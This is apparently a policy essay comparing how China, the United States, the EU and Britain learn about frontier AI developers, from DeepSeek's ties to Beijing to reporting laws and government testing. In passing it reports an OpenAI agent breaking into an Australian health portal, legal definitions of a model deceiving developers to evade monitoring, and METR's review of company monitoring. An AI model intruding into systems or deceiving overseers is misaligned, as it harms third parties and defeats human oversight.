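Local officials had the best opportunity to get to know DeepSeek. *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025) notes that the company's offices are in a state-subsidised innovation corridor in Hangzhou. Since 2019 Zhejiang has also had a "chain leader" system, in which senior officials work closely with the leading companies in each supply chain. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* says that the premier toured the corridor at the end of 2024, but it mentions no visit to DeepSeek.

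There is little evidence that anyone used the opportunity. ChinaTalk's *How Hangzhou Spawned Deepseek and Unitree* describes a city government that provides services to companies without telling them what to do. The economist Lu Ming concludes in The East is Read's *Lu Ming on the lesson for local govts from DeepSeek's emergence* that other local governments should "let go" as well. This approach may be good for growth, but it gives a city fewer occasions to find out what its companies are working on. The state also owned no stake in DeepSeek at the time, so officials could not learn about it as shareholders.

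Even after DeepSeek released R1, Zhejiang's officials did not have easy access to the company. It was absent when the province's Party secretary met local technology companies in February 2025. Trivium China (2025) guessed that DeepSeek had turned down the invitation, perhaps because the province could not help with the company's main problem, a shortage of computing power.

### Prior knowledge or surprise?

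Liang's invitation to Zhongnanhai is the strongest evidence that Beijing knew about DeepSeek before R1 came out. He was one of nine people asked to speak, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*, and the only one from a company that makes large language models. A year earlier the AI guest had been Robin Li of Baidu. R1 came out on the day of the meeting, and officials draw up the premier's guest list in advance, so somebody must have already noticed that DeepSeek had taken the lead from Baidu.

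They could have done this without knowing about R1. V3 had been public for 25 days and had already made DeepSeek famous among specialists. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: The View from China* (2025) reports that China's own AI community had rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. If rival engineers noticed DeepSeek only that month, the premier's staff were quick to notice it by mid-January.

The evidence of surprise is mostly indirect. The Carnegie Endowment infers it from the leaders' new confidence and the policies that followed. *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich 2025) calls DeepSeek an outlier without strong government ties, and an example of innovation coming from where the government least expects it. The Zhejiang Party committee's propaganda department published its commentary on DeepSeek on 28 January, during the Lunar New Year holiday. Pekingnology's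 *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* expresses sympathy for the officials who had to work overtime to write it. If the department had expected the news, it could have written the commentary before the holiday.

But the officials may have been surprised by the reaction to R1 rather than by R1 itself. Foreign media took nearly a week to notice the model, and then American technology shares fell sharply. An official could have known exactly how good R1 was and still not foreseen the fall, since hardly any investors did.

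Other observers thought the company and the state were close all along. In *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, Yam and Ha (2025) suggested that government ties could explain DeepSeek's rapid progress. Their article for Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, highlights the meeting with the premier, but DeepSeek had already finished the model by then. The Jamestown Foundation looked into online rumours that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was behind the company and found nothing to confirm them.

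The premier's office probably knew by mid-January that DeepSeek was China's most promising developer, but not how much R1 would matter. It is impossible to tell whether Liang had described R1 to any official beforehand. ChinaTalk complains in *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* that the official summary of the meeting says only that the guests "shared their insights" on development and the government's work.

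### Passports and investors

On 17 February, Liang joined the heads of Tencent and Meituan at a meeting between Xi Jinping and leading entrepreneurs, Fortune (2025) reported. Restrictions followed within weeks, including Zhejiang's screening of investors. According to three people cited in Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, DeepSeek's executives had restricted some research staff's travel abroad.

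The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* could not establish whether the company or the authorities imposed the travel rule. By May 2026 similar rules had spread to other private developers, and employers sometimes called them company policy and sometimes government guidance, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, which like The Next Web relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says some founders, researchers and executives at DeepSeek and Alibaba now need approval from "relevant authorities" to leave the country. The sources did not say how many people this affects.

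These rules mainly prevent leaks. Officials learn nothing if an employer keeps the passports in its own safe, but they learn a little from an approval procedure. Suppose an engineer at the start-up behind Heron, the invented chatbot, wants to attend a conference in Singapore. An official has to know the engineer's name, job and destination, and judge how sensitive the work is, because the limits depend on its strategic importance. After a year of such requests, the authorities would have a fairly good list of the start-up's key researchers and their specialities, which is level 2 knowledge about staff. They would not have the results of anyone's experiments unless the official asked for them before signing.

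Screening investors works much the same way. Zhejiang learns who wants to invest in DeepSeek, and perhaps why, but the investors know little about the company's research.

The rules may even leave the state with less information. Engineers who go to foreign conferences come back with an idea of how far ahead or behind their own company is. If they stay at home, they and the officials who might have asked them have to rely on published papers.

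### The dictator's dilemma

Scholars have long argued that authoritarian rulers are badly informed for reasons unrelated to technology. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma. People who fear a ruler profess loyalty whether they feel it or not. The more power the ruler has to punish them, the less he can rely on what they profess, so a ruler with great power may have very little idea who really supports him.

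Officials have the same reason to mislead their superiors. A county head who reports a failure may take the blame, while a neighbour who reports success gets promoted. Each level of government may improve the story slightly, and after four or five levels the account that reaches Beijing is quite different from what happened.

Jeremy Wallace, a political scientist, found signs of this in Chinese statistics. In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), he compared the economic growth that provinces reported with the growth of their electricity consumption, which is harder to falsify. The two normally move together, but reported growth exceeded growth in electricity use by more in years when a province changed its leaders, when good figures were most useful to a career. His later book, *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022), argues that because the leadership judged officials by a few numbers, above all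 growth, it saw little of the pollution, debt and corruption that it did not measure.

Martin Dimitrov is more impressed by what such governments manage to find out. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), which draws on evidence from communist Europe and China, he argues that one-party states know about the dilemma and build institutions to get round it. State security, the Party and journalists writing confidential reports for the leadership all send information upwards separately, so that leaders can compare their accounts. Complaints from ordinary people also reveal problems that local officials would rather hide.

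Dimitrov's argument is less useful for AI developers because the institutions he studied exist mainly to monitor discontent among the population. Thousands of people will complain about a polluted river, but hardly anyone outside a company knows enough about its unreleased models to complain. An engineer worried about an experiment could write to the authorities, but the letter would have to reach officials who could understand it.

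### A chip factory in Wuhan

The chip maker HSMC shows how far a local government can mislead itself and others about a technology company. People with no record in making chips founded it in Wuhan in 2017, with a planned investment of about 128 billion yuan, and promised to produce some of the most advanced chips in China. The project looked sound because a district government backed it and a famous former executive of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC agreed to run it. In late 2019 HSMC held a ceremony for the arrival of a Dutch lithography machine, and soon afterwards it used the machine as collateral for a bank loan.

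The district admitted in July 2020 that the project had a large funding gap and might stall. That October the NDRC criticised companies with no experience, no technology and no talent for rushing into the chip industry. The district took over HSMC the following month, and the factory never went into production. For almost three years the officials closest to the project had been its sponsors, so they had little reason to ask whether the founders could make a chip and a good deal to lose if the answer was no.

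National ministries can exaggerate too. In September 2024 MIIT promoted Chinese lithography machines as a breakthrough, although they were well behind those of the Dutch company ASML, according to a summary in the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*. The ministry's engineers may have known about the gap and told their superiors privately.

Officials oversold HSMC because they had staked money and reputations on it, but nobody in government had staked anything on DeepSeek, so nobody had a reason to write to Beijing about it. Officials who report on their own projects will tend to exaggerate them and overlook other companies. A leader can correct for the exaggeration and still not hear about the companies left out.

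### Who would notice, and who would tell?

The agencies that deal with AI developers have their own weaknesses, starting with a shortage of people who can judge a model. There is no public figure for how many of the CAC's staff could assess a model's ability to hack or do research, and its audits of political answers do not require that skill. Trivium China estimated in 2025 that the agency was approving 250 to 300 generative tools a month. That is 12 to 14 every working day, most of them under the lighter algorithm procedure. At that rate, reviewers have little time to notice when one stands out.

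The problem gets worse if the CAC has outsourced some of its testing, as some of the lawyers told Bit Wise. A contractor hired to find forbidden answers may notice that a model writes remarkably good code, but need not report this unless the contract covers coding ability.

In January 2025, the state's knowledge of DeepSeek was scattered across several bodies. The science ministry had an application from its parent company, CAICT had its signature, the CAC probably had a filing, and Hangzhou officials had the company in their city. None of this was remarkable by itself. An official who combined it with the V3 paper and High-Flyer's chip purchases would have had a good case for calling on Liang early. There is no sign that any office was responsible for putting this information together.

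Provinces add distortions of the kind Wallace found. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, aims to have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Its officials could reach that target partly by relabelling ordinary software companies as AI companies. The Diplomat's *Should Beijing Get Credit for Incubating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Guangdong's Party chief praised DeepSeek in a speech that mentioned industrial policies and related terms 79 times, and called on cities to do more. A mayor who has heard that speech will want to report a local equivalent of DeepSeek and will be reluctant to admit that it is far behind. There is no known case of a province hiding a developer's failure or a dangerous experiment from Beijing, though a successful concealment would leave no record.

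Democratic governments have some of these problems too. R1 also surprised American officials, and The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* lists public articles that could have alerted them, including reports on DeepSeek's aims and its large new office in Beijing. Private analysts had been following the company for some time. A shortage of people reading the right papers can explain why American intelligence missed DeepSeek, while fear of a dictator cannot, and the same shortage may explain much of what happened in Beijing.

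### Open papers, state laboratories and shared committees

Chinese officials do not depend entirely on reports from below, because many developers publish their weights and describe their methods. The practice has spread since R1. Even Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has released some of its flagship weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Local officials cannot exaggerate what these models can do, because a laboratory in Beijing can download and test them. But foreign governments can test them on the same day, and the weights reveal nothing about a developer's next model.

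The state has institutes that can do such testing. By the end of 2024 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* had counted at least three government-backed institutions that published tests of dangerous abilities in advanced models. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the state's main AI research institutes, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and carrying out AI research without supervision. None of the models crossed the laboratory's red lines.

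These tests go well beyond the CAC's filing standard, and the people who run them could explain the results to a minister. But they mostly cover models that are already public, so the state usually learns what a model can do only after its release. The test of research ability has limited relevance to level 4, because it can show that a released model is able to run experiments but not whether DeepSeek's engineers already leave most of their experiments to a better one.

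In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. It claims strong government support, and the Carnegie Endowment finds that claim credible. The association is a network of existing bodies, and there is no public sign that developers have to give it their unreleased models.

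Experts also carry information between companies and the state in person. Around the time of R1, MIIT set up a 41-member committee to write AI standards, with CAICT as its secretariat. Engineers from Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei sit on it with researchers from state institutes. To agree on how to test a large model, they have to discuss what the best ones can do, and CAICT staff may learn more from talking to the engineers informally than from company filings. But the companies are competitors and will not want to reveal their next models in front of one another. DeepSeek is not among the members that ChinaTalk names.

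DeepSeek has become slightly more accessible. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reports that a DeepSeek researcher spoke about the effects of AI at the state-backed World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, did not attend, although the founders of the other five companies on stage did.

The premier's symposium has also continued. In January 2026 the guest from the AI industry was Yan Junjie of MiniMax, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*. The symposium is the most direct channel, since no county, province or ministry can alter what a founder tells the premier, but a founder can convey very little there. If the 2025 meeting lasted three hours and the nine speakers shared the time equally, Liang had 20 minutes, and the subject was a report on the work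 of the entire government.

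## What the United States, the European Union and Britain can see of their developers

In the European Union, a developer that plans a large enough training run must report it within two weeks, often before the model exists. No Chinese rule requires developers to report a training run solely because of its size. American and British officials see unreleased models mainly because companies agree to show them.

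The United States is the only one of the three with several leading developers of its own. The EU's best known is Mistral in Paris, and Britain's is Google DeepMind, which has an American owner. But the EU applies its rules to every company that offers a model on its market, so most of what it learns concerns American developers.

### Two weeks' notice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk that could affect Europe as a whole. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk because of its performance or how widely people use it (EY, 2025).

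A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 52* page. A recital to the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

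Suppose the start-up behind Heron, the invented chatbot, wants to offer Heron 2 in Europe as well. Training takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. On 1 March the company reserves 10,000 H200 chips for a run that starts on 1 April. It can already calculate that the run will pass the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March. Together the chips perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so training passes the threshold around 30 April and ends less than a week later. The Commission would therefore know about the model more than six weeks before it passed the threshold.

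The notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition, in effect an estimate of its training compute. Such an estimate is level 2 knowledge. The CAC's published filing requirements do not mention it, so a Chinese developer that followed both sets of rules might give the Commission an estimate it had not given the CAC. It is unclear how many Chinese developers have notified the Commission.

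The duty has a gap like the one in the Chinese filing. The act applies to models that companies place on the European market, and another of its recitals largely excludes models that a company uses only for internal purposes. A developer that kept a model in-house to run experiments could argue that it had nothing to notify.

### The model report

Companies can show they meet the EU AI Act's safety duties by following a code of practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. It focuses on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 covers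 nearly the same four.

Under the code, a company sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The report covers:

- the model's architecture and abilities, and how the company trained it;
- the tests the company ran, their results and its reasons for going ahead;
- how the company uses the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models;
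- any new architecture or training method that could change the risks from other companies' models too.

The first two items provide knowledge at levels 2 and 3, though the results may arrive on launch day. The other two come closer to level 4 than anything in the Chinese filing. A company that lets its model design experiments should say so in the report. It does not have to say how much this has sped up its research, and a statement such as "we use the model for coding and evaluation" might describe a minor convenience or most of the laboratory's work.

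The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to people's health. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days. The duty to report is in the act itself, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, and also binds companies that did not sign the code. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies a little less reluctant to report.

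### Weights, source code and no logs

Until 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office could ask developers questions but could not punish a refusal. Since then it has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, whereas the maximum fine for refusing a request under China's data law is about $74,000.

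The European Commission's *Article 91* page sets out the Commission's power to demand documents from developers. Developers have to keep technical documentation on matters such as architecture, training data and compute, and the Commission may ask for this and anything else it needs to check compliance. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request. Under China's intelligence law, an official has to know what to ask for, which weakens the law. The EU's rules lessen this problem.

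The AI Office can also test a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says it may do so when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when there is a systemic risk to investigate. The detailed rules came in July, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials may ask for a model's weights, source code, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access the company's own employees have. They can make the company switch off logging that would show what they tested. An outside expert who tests for the Commission must disclose any interests, and the Commission looks at the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous year.

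Chinese officials get test accounts with the filters switched off, but no published Chinese rule written for AI entitles them to a developer's model weights. On paper, the EU has broader powers than any other government in this comparison.

The AI Office may seldom use its formal powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its tool of first choice and says it may turn to the formal powers where dialogue is not enough. These dialogues began in 2025, and companies have been sending in information since. Outsiders know about as little of what was said in them as they do of the CAC's meetings with Chinese developers.

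### Sacramento and Albany

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but California has a state law, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold and the same figure as in China's draft export list. The total includes later training, such as reinforcement learning.

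Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers must report such deception even if nobody has been hurt and the model has no users.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This requirement is the closest any American law comes to compulsory level 3 reporting, because it covers models that the public may not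 see for months. A summary might mention that AI agents now run most experiments, but only if the company thinks this is relevant.

The revenue test would exempt an American company with revenue like DeepSeek's, which was only about $70 million in the first seven months of 2026. A laboratory that sold nothing and spent all its investors' money on automating research would have to report incidents but would not have to send the summaries.

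California also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer who believes that a summary omits something important can tell the state attorney general. China's rules for AI developers have no obvious equivalent to these provisions.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's law closely but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to deal with developers. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

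| Rule | Who must report | What officials receive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Notice of the model, with evidence | Two weeks after the company knows |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Model report with test results | Normally by launch |
| California, incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
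| California, internal use | The same, with revenue above $500 million | Summary of risk assessments | Every three months, or as proposed |
| New York, from 2027 | Large developers | Incident report | 72 hours |

### Thirty days before whom?

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies training models using more than 10²⁶ operations to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

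The present US arrangement is voluntary and rests on Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may ask whether a model they are still developing is covered. If it is, they may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

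The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to partners, such as banks or software companies that need time to fix their systems, and the public may have to wait much longer. If partners get a model on 1 February and the public gets it on 1 March, the government could have it from 2 January, 58 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company that handed over its model the evening before the partner release would also fit the wording.

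The order defines covered models by their hacking ability alone. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing AI experiments would not be covered, although it would matter more for level 4. The two abilities tend to go together, though, because both depend on programming.

The US government finished the detailed framework in August but has not published it. The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, will know the details. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, lists what this leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether participants may still share their models with foreign governments. A Semafor columnist thinks the secrecy hides very little, because officials have yet to work out how to evaluate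 these models properly.

The government was already testing models before the order. Since 2024, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed agreements too. TokenFeed's blog post *The Government Gets Early Access to AI* reports more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Companies hand over versions with weakened safeguards, and the testing takes place in classified facilities.

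CAISI's testers have about the same access as the CAC gets from unfiltered test accounts, but they use it to look for threats to national security rather than forbidden answers. The weakness of the American system is that the company picks which model is tested. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, calls undisclosed models an important loophole, since the best systems are often ones that a company has just finished training and only its staff know about.

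### How voluntary is it?

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. It suspended access for all customers rather than try to work out which ones the directive covered, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The models became available again on 1 July.

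Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the decision as arbitrary and says a report from Amazon had apparently prompted it. The report concerned a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. If that is right, the government had the power to stop one of the world's most capable models but limited knowledge of it. It acted after Anthropic had already put the model on sale, and in response to a problem its own tests had not found.

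When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it said it had already shown officials its plans and the model's abilities, and was starting with a small group of partners at the officials' request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank regularly opposes this administration, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. Still, a company that has seen a competitor's model disappear from the market will probably answer officials' questions about its own next model.

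China's filing requirement for chatbots became a licence in much the same way, but it has more written rules. A Chinese developer can look up, for example, how many test questions it has to prepare.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to require companies to give it access to a model. The government founded it in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park where leading companies agreed to let governments test their systems. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had still not given the institute access to their models before release.

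Cooperation has improved since then. The institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, and by December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Unlike most regulators, it has a large technical staff, many of whom used to work for the developers. They can recognise a surprising result, which staff at the CAC or the California office may not be able to do.

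Companies can withdraw this access whenever they like, and the US government might end it too. If the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing covered models with foreign governments, the institute could lose early access to the models it most wants to test. Britain requires companies to disclose information only about ownership. Under the National Security and Investment Act, a buyer that wants more than a quarter of certain British AI companies must notify the government first. This requirement resembles China's security review of foreign investment, but officials learn little about research from it.

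### What companies publish

Officials in all three places can learn a lot from what developers publish. American developers usually release a major model with a system card, a long document that describes how they tested the model and what they found. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. Part of this disclosure is no longer voluntary, because California now requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model.

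Some companies publish figures at level 4. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In October, the company disclosed in a securities filing that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of its code contributions in September. A company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits, so the second figure is harder to exaggerate than the first.

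The 26 per cent figure depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and another company might count differently. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. An official cannot tell from these statements whether the two companies are at different stages or measuring different things, or whether Google's situation changed in a few weeks.

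Outside evaluators can check some of these claims. METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, has six staff with employee-like access to Anthropic. The company can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It also called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version made METR suspect that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

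Two days later METR, a nonprofit, published the results of a three-week test of the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, but it now does so for its most capable models. No law required either company to give METR access. Governments received the findings at the same time as the public, and until then METR knew more about OpenAI's monitoring than most of the officials responsible for AI safety.

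Chinese developers publish more about their methods than about their safety tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, counted 857 Chinese models and found that only nine, about 1 per cent, were launched with safety results. Comparing this with American system cards is somewhat unfair, because China has only dozens of developers and most of the 857 must be minor versions or small models that would hardly need a card. Still, a Chinese official who tried to track dangerous abilities through launch documents would find very little. State laboratories provide some of the missing information by testing models after release.

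### A breach in June, a letter in September

Voluntary reporting works badly when the news would embarrass the company. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

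The stricter rules elsewhere probably would not have required a report of this intrusion. California's definition of a critical incident requires an injury, a death or a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and an intrusion with minor effects probably meets none of these. The European code's five-day deadline might have applied if the portal had been in Europe and the AI Office had considered the breach serious.

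The same companies can be quick to report a discovery when they think it is dangerous. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and state secrets, and the companies told the US government before publishing them. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. According to The New York Times, the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research. They did not announce a pause in the statement.

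This is level 3 knowledge of the most sensitive kind, because it shows capabilities of the companies' models that the public does not yet know of. No statute required the companies to share it, but they had good reasons to, since the NSA is one of the few bodies able to judge such a finding and no company wants to be blamed for a broken cipher. They had no comparable reason to contact the Australian government in June.

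### Four governments, four levels

In the table, "compulsory" means a published rule obliges at least some developers to provide the information. "Voluntary" means officials have it because companies agreed to share or publish it, even if under pressure. "Unknown" means no published rule requires it and there is no reliable evidence that officials receive it. All four governments can also try any AI service that is open to the public.

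| Level | China | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How a released service behaves | **Compulsory:** tests of public chatbots before launch | **Voluntary:** federal testing. **Compulsory:** serious incidents, in California | **Compulsory:** serious incidents; tests on demand | **Voluntary:** tests by the institute |
| 2. How a model was built | **Compulsory:** training data; plans for listed research; reasons for buying foreign chips. **Unknown:** total training compute | **Voluntary:** no federal duty since January 2025 | **Compulsory:** notice above 10²⁵ operations; technical documents on request | **Voluntary:** whatever companies share |
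| 3. What unreleased models can do | **Compulsory:** unfiltered access shortly before a public launch. **Unknown:** whether officials test for dangerous abilities | **Voluntary:** early access for CAISI and under the June order. **Compulsory:** summaries of risk from internal use, in California | **Compulsory:** risk assessment of models bound for the market. **Voluntary:** the code's detailed report, normally by launch | **Voluntary:** early access for the institute |
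| 4. How fast research is moving | **Unknown** | **Voluntary:** published figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind | **Voluntary:** signatories describe how they use models to develop others. **Unknown:** the pace | **Voluntary:** the same published figures. **Unknown:** anything more |
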